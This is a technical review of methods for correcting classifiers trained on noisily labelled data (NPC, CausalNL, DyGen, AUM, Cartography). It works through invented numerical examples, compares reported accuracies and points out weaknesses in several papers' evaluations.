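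NPC sets the prior's parameters by a nearest-neighbour vote. It finds the k examples closest to x among those that the classifier predicts with high confidence, and takes their most common label, ȳ. The parameter is δ + ρ for class ȳ and δ for every other class. Bae and colleagues always set δ to 1, so ρ alone controls how strongly the prior favours ȳ.

The vote depends on the classifier's confidence, which determines which examples can vote, and on its internal representation, which determines which of them are close.

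### Training without true labels

NPC has the structure of a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks that learn hidden quantities by trying to reproduce observed ones:

1. The encoder receives x and ŷ and outputs a positive number α̂ for each class. These numbers are the parameters of a second Dirichlet distribution, the posterior q(y | ŷ, x).
2. NPC draws a list of class probabilities y from this posterior.
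3. The decoder receives x and y and outputs a probability for each possible prediction.
4. Training adjusts both networks to raise the objective

E[log p(ŷ | y, x)] − KL(q(y | ŷ, x) ‖ p(y | x))

The first term is high when the decoder gives a high probability to the classifier's prediction. The second penalizes moving the posterior away from the prior p(y | x). KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two distributions differ and is zero if they are the same.

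To draw from a Dirichlet distribution, NPC draws one gamma-distributed random number per class and divides each by their total. It computes the penalty for these gamma distributions, where it has a simple form:

Σₖ [ln Γ(αₖ) − ln Γ(α̂ₖ) + (α̂ₖ − αₖ) ψ(α̂ₖ)]

Here α is a parameter of the prior, Γ extends the factorial to fractions, and ψ is the slope of ln Γ.

The first term alone would not make y the true label, because the two networks could use "science" as a code for the prediction "business" and still reproduce every prediction. The prior ties each class to its meaning. *Correcting Noisy Multilabel Predictions* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) likewise attributes NPC's success to the penalty term.

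Huang and colleagues found that NPC fails when this term is too weak to guide training. In their data, an image can have several of 20 labels, typically one to three. Two distributions that agree on the many absent labels have a small divergence even if they disagree on the few that are present. When they extended NPC to such data, its training loss fell steadily to below 1, while its validation and test losses fluctuated around 50.

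### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. A classifier sorts articles into technology, science and business, and gives the telescope article probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The neighbours vote for science and ρ is 2, so the prior's parameters are (1, 3, 1). The encoder runs once for each possible prediction. To turn its output into a row of H, NPC takes the most likely list of probabilities, or mode, of each posterior:

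Hₖⱼ = (α̂ⱼ − 1) / (Σᵢ α̂ᵢ − K)

This is the mode only if no parameter is below 1.

| Possible prediction | Probability | Posterior parameters (technology, science, business) | Row of H | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | 0.5 | 2.5, 3, 1 | 0.43, 0.57, 0 | 0.77 |
| Science | 0.3 | 1, 5, 1 | 0, 1, 0 | 0.53 |
| Business | 0.2 | 1, 3, 2 | 0, 0.67, 0.33 | 0.42 |

Weighting the rows by the classifier's probabilities gives the corrected prediction:

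- Technology: 0.5 × 0.43 = 0.21
- Science: 0.5 × 0.57 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.67 = 0.72
- Business: 0.2 × 0.33 = 0.07

The answer changes from technology to science, but this depends on the neighbours. If they had voted for technology, the prior would have been (3, 1, 1). If the encoder had then added the same amounts, the result would have been 0.78 for technology, 0.15 for science and 0.07 for business.

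Using the mode also makes the result more confident. Using the averages of the three posteriors instead would give 0.27, 0.55 and 0.19, which is the same answer with less certainty. An encoder that returned the prior unchanged would put all the probability on the neighbours' choice, however small ρ was. This is another reason not to treat NPC's probabilities as calibrated.

### Results at moderate noise

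Bae and colleagues applied NPC to classifiers from 13 training methods on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. They tested each dataset with clean labels and with eight kinds of artificial label noise, which makes 351 combinations, and averaged each over five runs. The paper reports significant gains in 341 of them, but that count seems to include ties, since the averages in its tables show accuracy falling in ten combinations and staying the same to one decimal place in eight more.

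The combinations are also not all independent. On CIFAR-10, ordinary training, symmetric cross-entropy and label smoothing (which softens the training labels) have identical starting accuracies in all nine conditions, which suggests that they share one set of results.

These are the accuracies for ordinary training:

| Label noise | Fashion-MNIST, before | After NPC | CIFAR-10, before | After NPC |
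|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 88.4% | 86.9% | 89.0% |
| 20% symmetric | 74.0% | 84.0% | 73.1% | 80.8% |
| 40% asymmetric | 77.3% | 86.2% | 71.4% | 78.8% |
| 40% instance-dependent | 52.1% | 74.5% | 53.9% | 59.9% |
| 40%, most difficult examples | 67.3% | 69.4% | 61.8% | 64.3% |

(With the asymmetric noise, fewer than 40 percent of all labels are wrong.)

NPC helped least when the noise targeted difficult examples. These examples probably lie close together, so their neighbours also have wrong labels and the vote repeats the error. The small gains with clean labels show that NPC can also correct some mistakes that label noise didn't cause.

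Bae and colleagues then tested eight of the training methods on two datasets with real labelling errors, Clothing1M and Food-101 (photographs of 101 dishes). Accuracy improved significantly in 13 of the 16 cases.

| Training method | Food-101, before | After NPC | Clothing1M, before | After NPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 78.4% | 80.2% | 68.1% | 70.8% |
| Early stopping | 73.2% | 76.8% | 67.1% | 70.2% |
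| Forward (uses an estimate of T) | 83.8% | 83.8% | 66.9% | 70.0% |
| DualT (estimates T in two parts) | 57.5% | 61.8% | 70.2% | 70.0% |

On Food-101, the neighbour vote was a poor classifier on its own. With ordinary training it reached 67.3 percent, 11 points below the network it came from, yet NPC improved on both. A weak prior can therefore be useful if the posterior combines it with good predictions. But NPC wasn't always the best way to correct a trained classifier. RoG, which discards outliers and fits a simple statistical model to the network's features, reached 83.8 percent on Food-101 with one of the eight classifiers, compared with 79.0 percent for NPC.

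On MNIST, NPC took about one seventeenth as long as the fastest method that estimates T, presumably not counting the time to train the original classifier. Applying NPC repeatedly to its own output brought no further gain.

### Results at 80 percent noise

The only condition in these experiments with more than half the labels wrong is 80 percent symmetric noise. NPC's results there varied widely:

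| Training method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 29.7% → 36.6% | 27.0% → 35.8% | 15.1% → 17.0% |
| Early stopping | 57.8% → 75.0% | 49.5% → 62.9% | 18.0% → 18.2% |
| Co-teaching | 69.6% → 74.8% | 64.2% → 66.0% | 29.7% → 32.1% |
| REL (updates only the most important weights) | 79.4% → 84.9% | 70.1% → 70.3% | 21.2% → 26.0% |
| Joint (relabels the data during training) | 22.0% → 21.9% | 6.0% → 6.0% | 8.3% → 8.3% |

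The choice of training method mattered far more than NPC. On Fashion-MNIST, REL without NPC was almost twice as accurate as ordinary training with NPC. NPC improved accuracy most when it followed early stopping. A network that has memorised little still makes many mistakes, but its representation probably places most images near others of the same class, so NPC can use an image's neighbours to correct them.

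On CIFAR-10, even the small gain after ordinary training is doubtful. The two other methods that started at 15.1 percent accuracy reached only 15.2 and 15.5 percent with NPC. Joint had apparently collapsed, with accuracy below the 10 percent expected from guessing. When a classifier gives almost the same output for every image, NPC has no useful predictions or neighbours to draw on.

Poor predictions alone don't explain the modest gains. If a classifier is right 27 percent of the time and its mistakes are spread evenly over nine other classes, it predicts each wrong one about 8 percent of the time. A vote among enough neighbours of the same true class would then almost always pick the correct class. NPC reached only 35.8 percent accuracy on Fashion-MNIST, so the neighbours probably often belonged to other classes or shared the same mistakes.

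Results on text also suggest that the benefit of correction depends on more than the starting classifier's accuracy. *Partial Label Supervision for Agnostic Generative Noisy Label Learning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compares methods on AG News, a four-class set of news articles, with 40 percent symmetric noise. A normally trained language model had 78.2 percent accuracy, and NPC, presumably applied to that model, scored 75.0 percent. Applied instead to a set of models trained with a penalty for disagreeing with one another, NPC raised accuracy from 78.4 to 83.2 percent. The two starting points were almost equally accurate, but the penalty may have limited memorisation, which would have left better neighbours and more trustworthy confidence.

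Liu and colleagues see a general weakness here. NPC's prior relies on confident predictions, which may be wrong when labels are very noisy.

Bae and colleagues also tried a softer prior, which raises the parameters of the two classes with the most votes, each in proportion to its share. On CIFAR-10 with 40 percent instance-dependent noise, the softer prior raised NPC's accuracy from 59.9 to 64.6 percent after ordinary training and from 63.3 to 76.4 percent after Forward. At 80 percent symmetric noise, the gain after ordinary training was only one point, because a softer vote still comes from the same poor representation.

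### Models that also generate the input

NPC takes the input as given. CausalNL, the method of Yao, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning under a Structural Causal Model*, also models how the input arose. Their example is a photograph of a house number. The number determines what is on the plate, and the camera then records the plate under certain lighting and from a certain angle. A worker who looks at the photograph supplies the noisy label. If z stands for lighting, angle, font and similar factors, the model is

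P(x, ỹ, y, z) = P(y) × P(z) × P(x | y, z) × P(ỹ | y, x)

When the true class helps cause the input, the inputs contain information about the classes regardless of how they are labelled. Yao and colleagues illustrate this with points that form two crescents, one per class, and 45 percent instance-dependent noise. Co-teaching failed to recover the true classes, but CausalNL recovered them when its latent variable z was limited to a single number per point, because each class then had to lie along a single curve.

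For photographs, z is also deliberately small, with only 25 numbers compared with the 3,072 in a CIFAR-10 image, so the network can reproduce the image better if y carries useful information as well. This makes y the number of a cluster of similar images, but doesn't determine which cluster is "cat". CausalNL matches clusters to classes using examples whose labels are probably correct, which it selects by co-teaching. Its prior for y is uniform, so it has to rely on the structure of the inputs where NPC relies on the neighbour vote.

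The benefit was greatest under heavy noise. These are the accuracies on CIFAR-10 with instance-dependent noise:

| Noise ratio | Ordinary training | Best of seven other methods | CausalNL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 75.8% | 81.0% | 81.5% |
| 40% | 62.5% | 73.4% | 77.5% |
| 50% | 39.4% | 50.4% | 77.4% |

On Clothing1M, CausalNL reached 72.2 percent, compared with 71.0 percent for the next best method. Yao and colleagues didn't prove that their model identifies the transition matrix and left that question to future work.

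Bae and colleagues raise two objections to generating the input x. First, variational autoencoders reproduce detailed images poorly, and a poor reconstruction can distort the estimate of T. Second, y and z become dependent once x is known. For example, an unclear digit may be a 7, or a 1 in an unusual font, so what we believe about the font affects what we believe about the digit. In a photograph of churros with chocolate, NPC relied mainly on the churros, while CausalNL also used the chocolate, which it needed to reproduce the picture. Huang and colleagues agree that reconstructing the input is unnecessary and may interfere with learning the labels.

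*Rethinking the Value of Labels for Instance-Dependent Label Noise Learning* (Deng, Zhang and Zhang, 2023) keeps a causal generative model but drops the explicit transition matrix. The method learns separate hidden factors for an image's content and style.

How NPC compares with CausalNL depends heavily on the set-up. In Bae and colleagues' main experiments, CausalNL reached 60.4 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 40 percent instance-dependent noise. With the network and image preprocessing that Yao and colleagues used, CausalNL reached 77.0 percent, close to its original result, and NPC reached 78.8 percent.

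#### Examples fixed and spoiled

Bae and colleagues also turned CausalNL into a method for correcting finished classifiers, by training it on a classifier's predictions instead of the noisy labels. They then counted the changes on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, with 20 percent symmetric noise:

| | NPC | CausalNL |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong predictions fixed | 1,038 | 7,596 |
| Correct predictions spoiled | 105 | 7,429 |
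| Net gain | 933 | 167 |

The original classifier had memorised almost all the labels, and predicted the true class for only 34 of the 10,018 mislabelled images. CausalNL corrected about three quarters of the mislabelled images but made almost a fifth of the correct predictions for the others wrong. NPC made very few correct predictions wrong but left nine tenths of the mislabelled images uncorrected. The paper calls NPC a "cautious corrector" and CausalNL a "risk taking corrector". NPC's caution is useful when most predictions are already right, as they were here. At 80 percent noise most predictions are wrong, so the same caution leaves many more errors in place.

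### Avoiding the choice of causal direction

CausalNL assumes that the class causes the input, and NPC treats the input as the cause of the class. Liu and colleagues propose a method that can follow either direction and doesn't need to generate images. They replace the probability of an image given its class with an estimate from the classifier's own output q:

p(x | y) ≈ q(y | x) / Σᵢ q(y | xᵢ)

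The sum is over the training examples, or in practice over the current batch. Suppose a batch contains three articles, and the classifier gives them science probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1. These add up to 1.6, so the estimates of p(x | science) are 0.56, 0.38 and 0.06. An article counts as typical of science if it accounts for a large share of the batch's total science probability.

The method is a form of expectation–maximisation (EM), which alternates between estimating hidden quantities and fitting a model to those estimates. Here, both parts become terms of a single loss:

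- One term trains a second network, which plays the role of T(x), to reproduce the noisy label from the input and the estimated true class.
- Another keeps the classifier's output close to p(x | y) × p(y), where p(y) is a separate prior for each example.
- The third keeps it close to p(ỹ | x, y) × p(y) if the class causes the input. If the input causes the class, p(x) replaces p(y) in this term.

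Since p(x) is the same for every class, the second version leaves the prior out of the third term.

The prior combines three sources. The first is the recorded label. The second is a label drawn from a running average of the classifier's past predictions, which makes it more likely that the true class is among the candidates. The third is a set of random labels, whose number grows with the estimated probability that the recorded label is wrong. With ten classes and a probability of 30 percent, the method draws three random labels. The prior is therefore broader for examples whose recorded labels are more doubtful.

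On CIFAR-10 with 50 percent instance-dependent noise, this method reached 90.6 percent accuracy, compared with 58.9 percent for ordinary training. The paper lists CausalNL at 67.4 percent in this condition, ten points below the figure Yao and colleagues reported, which looks like a copying error. In Yao and colleagues' experiments, ordinary training was almost 20 points less accurate than it was here, and CausalNL improved on it by 38 points. The newer method improved on ordinary training by 32 points, so its higher final accuracy doesn't show that it handles noise better.

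The speed advantage is clearer. On CIFAR-100, ordinary training took 2.1 hours, Liu and colleagues' method 2.3 hours and CausalNL 3.3 hours. InstanceGM, another method that generates images, took 30.5 hours.

Removing parts of the prior showed how much it contributed. These are the results on CIFAR-10 with 50 percent instance-dependent noise:

| Prior | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Complete | 90.6% |
| Without the random labels | 78.4% |
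| Without the classifier's past predictions | 66.6% |
| With the classifier's current top prediction instead of the running average | 15.3% |

When the prior favoured the classifier's current top prediction, accuracy fell to 20.2 percent even at 20 percent noise. That prediction is often wrong early in training, and a prior that favours it trains the classifier to repeat the mistake. NPC avoids this loop because its classifier is no longer being trained, but its prior can still repeat the classifier's confident errors. *MIND* (Ren, 2026), which presents a method for labels produced by other models, has a similar risk. The method builds each example's transition matrix from a few shared matrices, which it estimates by treating the classifier's current predictions as the true labels.

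The assumed causal direction made less difference. The version in which the class causes the input was slightly better on CIFAR-10 and Clothing1M. The version in which the input causes the class was better on Red Mini-ImageNet, a set of images in 100 classes with noise ratios of up to 80 percent, and on part of WebVision. Liu and colleagues suggest that the direction depends on how people collected the data. CIFAR-10 began with a list of classes, whereas ImageNet's makers gathered images first and labelled them afterwards. WebVision also began with a list, but they suggest that images belonging to none of the classes explain its result. Without a rule for choosing the direction in advance, users would need clean test labels to find the better version.

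At 80 percent noise on Red Mini-ImageNet, the better version reached 35.8 percent accuracy with one network and 40.7 percent with two, compared with 29.8 percent for ordinary training. Better priors therefore help at this noise ratio too, but most predictions are still wrong.

NPC can also correct the output of this newer method. On 20newsgroup with 40 percent symmetric noise, it raised the method's accuracy from 78.9 to 81.1 percent, and an ordinary language model's from 70.8 to 73.0 percent. DyGen, which keeps NPC's encoder and decoder but takes its prior from training dynamics, reached 79.6 percent in the same comparison. Later methods use a diffusion model to refine predictions gradually instead of correcting them once.

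## Building a prior from training dynamics

NPC's neighbour vote relies on the final classifier, which may already have memorised many wrong labels. DyGen, which Zhuang and colleagues developed for text, records where the network places each example after every epoch. Mislabelled examples tend to move differently from correctly labelled ones, and DyGen uses this difference to select which neighbours can vote.

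### How mislabelled examples move

DyGen first fine-tunes a language model such as BERT on the noisy labels. Because BERT was pretrained on large amounts of text, its embeddings already place articles on similar subjects near one another. A science article mislabelled "technology" therefore starts among the science articles and moves towards the technology articles as the network fits the wrong label.

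To measure this movement, DyGen computes a centre for each class after every epoch, which is the average position of all the examples recorded under that class. (The printed formula divides by the size of the whole training set instead of the class, presumably by mistake.) Let dᵢ(e) be the distance at epoch e between example i and the centre of its recorded class. Over E epochs, the mean and spread of this distance are

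μᵢ = (1/E) Σₑ dᵢ(e)

σᵢ = √[(1/E) Σₑ (dᵢ(e) − μᵢ)²]

and the example's score is μᵢ + σᵢ. A high score suggests a wrong label. With invented distances for two articles, both labelled "technology", the calculation looks like this:

| True topic | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 | Epoch 4 | Epoch 5 | Mean | Spread | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3.0 | 0.6 | 3.6 |
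| Science | 9 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 6.0 | 2.3 | 8.3 |

After the fifth epoch, the two articles are equally far from the centre. Only the earlier epochs reveal the error.

Zhuang and colleagues report that this pattern appeared consistently in more than 1,500 fine-tuning trials with BERT and related models. The learning rate must be low enough that the network doesn't fit the wrong labels before there is much movement to record. The pattern may also depend on the type of model. Hanafi, Jindal and colleagues found in *Identifying Noise in Human-Created Datasets using Training Dynamics from Generative Models* that error detectors built for models like BERT don't carry over directly to models that generate text one token at a time, because the two types learn differently.

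### From scores to a prior

DyGen turns the scores into a prior as follows:

1. Rank the training examples by score and treat the top β percent as suspect, where β is an estimate of the share of wrong labels.
2. For each suspect example, find its nearest neighbours among the remaining examples and take their most common recorded label.
3. Let every other example keep its recorded label.
4. Use these labels to set the Dirichlet prior. The chosen class gets a parameter of 3 and every other class gets 1.

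DyGen's prior has the same form as NPC's, but NPC takes a vote for every example and chooses the voters by the classifier's confidence. DyGen also gives its encoder and decoder the example's positions from all epochs, whereas NPC gives them only the input. A new article has no score because it has no recorded label, but the score is needed only for the prior, which is used only during training. After training, the encoder uses the article's positions and the classifier's prediction.

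Step 4 produces the same prior from a vote of six to five as from a vote of eleven to none, and it treats a recorded label that was almost flagged as suspect the same as one with a very low score. The prior also gets weaker as the number of classes grows. With four classes, the chosen class has an average prior probability of 3/6, or 50 percent, but with 20 classes it has only 3/22, or 14 percent.

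### Several copies that have to agree

DyGen trains several copies of the classifier and of the generative model, each from different random starting weights. For each example, it averages the copies' predicted probabilities and penalises every copy for departing from the average. If r is the average and pₘ is the prediction of copy m, out of M copies, the penalty is

(1/M) Σₘ KL(r ‖ pₘ)

Suppose there are two classes, science and technology, and three copies assign science probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. The average is 0.6, and the three divergences are 0.31, 0 and 0.19, so training pulls the first and third copies towards the average. The penalty applies only after a warm-up period, so that each copy has time to learn something first.

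Copies that memorise different random details will disagree about mislabelled examples, so the penalty discourages memorisation. It does not protect against an error that many examples share, because all the copies can learn it and agree. Zhuang and colleagues found that the number of copies made little difference to accuracy.

### Whether the prior matters more as noise grows

Zhuang and colleagues removed the parts of their method in every combination to see what each contributes. When they removed the dynamics-based prior, they replaced it with an ordinary neighbour vote. The table shows accuracy on 20newsgroup with both agreement penalties in place, followed by the gain from the dynamics-based prior with and without the penalty on the first-stage classifiers.

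| Label noise | Ordinary vote | Dynamics-based prior | Gain | Gain without first-stage agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% symmetric | 83.56% | 83.82% | 0.26 points | 1.87 points |
| 40% symmetric | 78.45% | 79.90% | 1.45 points | 3.41 points |
| 20% asymmetric | 83.57% | 83.63% | 0.06 points | 3.21 points |
| 40% asymmetric | 75.22% | 82.31% | 7.09 points | 17.75 points |
| 20% instance-dependent | 83.46% | 84.07% | 0.61 points | 1.37 points |
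| 40% instance-dependent | 80.89% | 81.54% | 0.65 points | 2.80 points |

With all the other parts present, the prior matters more at 40 percent noise than at 20 percent when the noise is symmetric or asymmetric, but hardly at all when it is instance-dependent. Without agreement among the first-stage classifiers, the prior's contribution rises with noise in all three cases. Agreement and the prior therefore have partly the same effect, because a first-stage classifier that has memorised less leaves fewer mistakes for the prior to correct.

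Adding first-stage agreement to the other parts raised accuracy by 1.6 to 3.6 points. This gain was larger than the one from the dynamics-based prior in every condition except 40 percent asymmetric noise. Second-stage agreement never added as much as one point on this dataset.

The large gain at 40 percent asymmetric noise makes sense, because a network can learn the errors as a pattern when all of a topic's mislabelled examples carry the label of one similar topic. The network can then become confident in those errors, and NPC's vote includes neighbours with confident but wrong predictions. The scores come partly from early epochs, before the network had fitted the errors, so they can exclude many of these neighbours.

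The ablation row with all three parts removed is unreliable as a baseline. According to the paper's description, this row should be NPC. It repeats the NPC result on ChemProt, a set of sentences about chemicals and proteins, but on 20newsgroup it repeats the results of the plain model without any correction. Using this row as the baseline would suggest that the dynamics-based prior alone gains 23 points on 20newsgroup at 40 percent asymmetric noise, when its gain over NPC is about 18. The comparisons in the table above don't use this row.

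Other datasets show a similar pattern, although only in a comparison of whole methods. The strongest rival trained a set of model copies to agree, then applied NPC. On AG News, which has four topics, raising the noise rate from 20 to 40 percent increased DyGen's lead over this rival from 1.7 to 6.6 points under symmetric noise and from 2.4 to 7.9 under asymmetric noise, but reduced it from 3.2 to 2.5 under instance-dependent noise. On WOS, a collection of research abstracts in 134 classes, DyGen never led by as much as 2 points.

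All of these experiments used correct labels to select the best model. For 20newsgroup, there were 2,263 correct labels, a quarter as many as the 9,051 noisy training labels. The rival methods also used correct labels for selection, so the comparison is fair, but someone with only noisy labels might not reach the same accuracy.

#### The prior on its own

Zhuang and colleagues also classified the 20newsgroup articles directly from the prior, without the generative model. The prior alone was about as accurate as the first-stage classifier, and sometimes more accurate, but less accurate than the full posterior. Bae and colleagues also found that NPC's posterior was clearly more accurate on CIFAR-10 than the neighbour vote alone. The generative model evidently corrects some of the prior's mistakes, probably because the classifier and the neighbour vote are often wrong about different examples.

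### Other measures of training dynamics

Like DyGen, two earlier measures, AUM and Cartography, are used to look for wrong labels during training, but they track the network's output instead of its embeddings. Zhuang and colleagues compared DyGen's prior with both.

#### AUM

*Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking* (Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) defines the margin as the network's raw score for the recorded class minus its highest raw score for any other class. The average margin over the epochs is the area under the margin, or AUM. If a photograph of a bird is labelled "dog", similar photographs push the network towards "bird" while this one pushes it towards "dog", so the margin stays negative for much of training.

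A ranking by AUM still needs a cut-off, and the method finds one without an estimate of the error rate:

1. Choose 1/(K + 1) of the training examples at random and assign them to an invented extra class, where K is the number of real classes.
2. Train the network until shortly before it would begin to memorise heavily, recording every example's AUM.
3. Take the 99th percentile of the AUMs in the invented class as the cut-off, and flag every other example at or below it.
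4. Repeat with a different random selection, to judge the examples used in the first round.

No photograph belongs to the invented class, so its members should behave like mislabelled examples. How well this works depends on the kind of noise. Suppose a network with ten real classes has learned the frequencies of the labels and memorised nothing. Its margins are then the logarithms of ratios between those frequencies:

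| Label noise | Correct label | Wrong label | Invented class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% symmetric | +1.79 | −2.60 | −1.79 |
| 80% symmetric | +0.69 | −0.81 | −0.69 |
| 40%, all errors to one class | +0.41 | −0.41 | −1.79 |

Under symmetric noise, wrongly labeled examples have lower margins than examples assigned to the invented class, so the method flags them, although the difference is small at 80 percent noise. When all the errors go to one class, each wrong label is common enough to look more plausible than the invented one, and the method misses it. Wrongly labeled examples still have lower margins than correctly labeled ones, so a good estimate of the error rate would separate the two.

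The experiments of Pleiss and colleagues on CIFAR-10 follow this pattern. They removed the flagged photographs and trained a new network on the rest:

| Label noise | Ordinary training | After removing flagged examples | Correct labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% symmetric | 36.7% | 82.1% | 89.2% |
| 80% symmetric | 16.6% | 54.4% | 87.4% |
| 20% asymmetric | 76.3% | 89.7% | 90.8% |
| 40% asymmetric | 56.3% | 58.7% | 89.2% |

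The method still works at 20 percent asymmetric noise, probably because the 99th percentile lies well above the invented class's average margin. At 40 percent, it finds too few of the errors to help much.

When noise is heavy, even an accurate detector leaves many wrong labels in the data it keeps. In the high-noise symmetric settings, the method found at least 90 percent of the wrong labels, and at least 90 percent of the labels it flagged were wrong. If both rates were exactly 90 percent, then among 1,000 examples with 80 percent noise, the method would flag 720 of the 800 wrong labels and 80 of the 200 correct ones. Of the 200 labels left, 80 would be wrong, or 40 percent. At 20 percent noise, the same rates would leave only 2.5 percent wrong.

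#### Cartography

*Dataset Cartography* (Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues, 2020) tracks the probability that the network gives to each example's recorded label at each epoch. It plots every example by the mean of this probability over epochs, called confidence, and its standard deviation, called variability. Most examples have high confidence and low variability. Those with low confidence and low variability are hard to learn, and many of them are mislabeled.

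To test this, they flipped 1 percent of the labels in WinoGrande, a set of fill-in-the-blank sentences, and trained a simple detector to find the flipped ones. The detector separated flipped from unflipped examples perfectly using only the mean, but did much worse using only the variability. On SNLI, a set of sentence pairs, it flagged about 15,000 of 500,000 original examples. In a sample, two of the researchers judged 76 percent of the flagged examples to be mislabelled or ambiguous, compared with 4 percent of the others.

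These results provide little evidence about heavy noise. With 1 percent of labels wrong, each error conflicts with nearly all the other examples, and the researchers flipped labels only on examples that had been easy for the network. With ten classes and 80 percent symmetric noise, a network that fits the label frequencies gives a correct label a probability of 0.20 and a wrong one 0.09, so random variation between examples can easily hide the difference.

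#### Comparing the priors

On 20newsgroup, Zhuang and colleagues found that a prior based on distances in embedding space corrected more examples than AUM, Cartography or NPC's neighbour vote, at every noise type and ratio they tried. The number of corrections doesn't show how many correct labels each prior spoiled, which matters because NPC and CausalNL differed so much on this.

The comparison may also have put Cartography at a disadvantage. Zhuang and colleagues describe it as treating a low mean and low variability as signs of error. But when Swayamdipta and colleagues flipped labels on purpose, those examples tended to become more variable. Consistent with that result, DyGen treats a large spread as a sign of error.

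*Learning Discriminative Dynamics with Label Corruption for Noisy Label Detection* (2024) argues that signals such as the training loss generalise poorly from one type of noise to another. Its method, DynaCor, deliberately corrupts labels and uses them to help it learn to recognise the training dynamics of wrong labels.

### When the neighbour vote fails

However DyGen chooses the voters, their labels come from the same noisy source as the label in question. Suppose an article could belong to only two topics and has eleven neighbours of the same true topic, whose labels are right or wrong independently. The vote is then right with these probabilities:

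| Chance that each label is right | Chance that the vote is right |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 99% |
| 0.7 | 92% |
| 0.6 | 75% |
| 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.4 | 25% |

Voting over more neighbours helps only when most of their labels are right. With 101 neighbours, the vote would be right about 98 percent of the time if each label had a 0.6 probability of being right, but only about 2 percent of the time if that probability were 0.4.

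This is also why choosing modestly better voters can be valuable. If DyGen's scores remove enough wrong labels to raise each voter's chance of being correct from 0.6 to 0.8, the vote's error rate falls from 25 percent to about 1 percent.

If the errors are spread over many classes, the vote can stay accurate with much more noise. With 20 topics and 60 percent symmetric noise, each neighbour's label is right with probability 0.4, as in the last row, but each wrong topic has a probability of only 0.03. A vote among eleven neighbours then gives the right topic about 90 percent of the time, with ties broken at random.

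Neighbours are rarely this independent. Suppose again that there are two topics, but labels are right with probability 0.8 in half of the neighbourhoods and 0.4 in the other half. The average is still 0.6, but the vote is right only 62 percent of the time. Instance-dependent noise tends to create such uneven neighbourhoods because it gives similar examples the same wrong label. This may be why the dynamics-based prior gained so little at 20 to 40 percent noise of this kind.

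#### The condition of no systematic bias

Zhuang and colleagues hypothesize that the difference in movement will remain unless a systematic bias outweighs what the correctly labelled examples have in common. They don't prove this, but a simple calculation suggests where the limit lies.

DyGen also computes the class centres from noisy labels. Suppose science and technology articles are equally common, a share ε of each is labelled as the other, and the two groups are a distance D apart early in training. The centre of the articles labelled "technology" then lies εD from the true technology articles and (1 − ε)D from the science articles. A wrong label therefore adds (1 − 2ε)D to an article's distance from the centre of its labelled class. This is 0.6D at 20 percent noise, 0.2D at 40 percent and zero at 50 percent. Above 50 percent, correctly labelled articles lie farther from the centre than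 mislabelled ones, so DyGen would mark correct labels as suspect and take its votes from the mislabelled articles.

When classes are equally common, symmetric noise pulls every centre towards the average of all the centres. Each centre's distance from that average shrinks to a fraction κ of its original value, where κ is the relative signal strength. With 20 classes, κ is 0.58 at 40 percent noise, 0.16 at 80 percent, and zero at the breakdown point of 95 percent.

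Systematic bias can mislabel most of one group of examples even when the overall noise ratio is low. Bai and colleagues, for example, relabelled landed aeroplanes as automobiles, and the nearest neighbours of these images are other landed aeroplanes with the same wrong label. A vote among neighbours will therefore keep the wrong label unless the scores mark almost all of the landed aeroplanes as suspect, leaving only other kinds of aeroplane in the vote.

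### Estimating the error rate

DyGen needs a value for β, the share of examples to treat as suspect. Zhuang and colleagues call it the estimated error rate but give no procedure for estimating it. With artificial noise, the true rate is known. If their experiments set β to that rate, DyGen used information that NPC doesn't require.

An estimate that is too low does more obvious damage than one that is too high. Take 1,000 examples of which 400 have wrong labels, and suppose the scores rank every wrong label above every correct one:

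| β | Wrong labels among the trusted examples | Correct labels marked as suspect |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 of 800 (25%) | 0 |
| 30% | 100 of 700 (14%) | 0 |
| 40% | 0 of 600 | 0 |
| 50% | 0 of 500 | 100 |
| 60% | 0 of 400 | 200 |

If β is too low, the mislabelled examples that the method misses still vote on other examples, and they keep their own wrong labels as priors. If β is too high, the method also replaces some correct labels with the result of a vote. The vote will often return the same label, but it is least reliable for the correctly labelled examples with the highest scores. These are unusual examples, such as a science article written like a product review, and their neighbours are the most likely to belong to another topic. A high β can also leave a rare class with too few trusted examples to win a vote.

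Using a single cut-off for all classes is another problem. If science articles vary more than business articles, they lie further from the centre of their class even when their labels are correct, so DyGen marks too many of them as suspect and misses errors in business. The paper doesn't test a separate cut-off for each class or the effect of a wrong β.

The simplest way to estimate the label error rate is to check a random sample by hand. If 40 percent of the labels are wrong, checking 100 of them gives an estimate with a standard error of about 5 points, and checking 400 halves that. Methods that estimate the transition matrix T can also be used to estimate this rate, but they need assumptions that may fail under heavy noise.

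### Results at 50 percent noise and above

Zhuang and colleagues say that DyGen is robust at noise ratios of 50 percent and above, and that its lead over other methods grows with the noise. Their evidence is a plotted curve for 20newsgroup, with no table of values. For the same dataset with 60 percent symmetric noise, *Noise-Robust Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Language Models via External Guidance* (2023) reports accuracies of 61.9 percent for an ordinary BERT model, 64.2 percent for a set of copies trained to agree, and 64.4 percent for NPC. NPC's ordinary neighbour vote thus adds little at this noise level, which leaves room for a better prior, but the comparison doesn't include DyGen.

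A dataset with 20 topics is also a lenient test if the errors are symmetric. At 50 percent noise, the true topic is still 19 times as common as any wrong one, and the relative signal strength is 0.47. With two classes, 26 percent noise would give the same signal strength.

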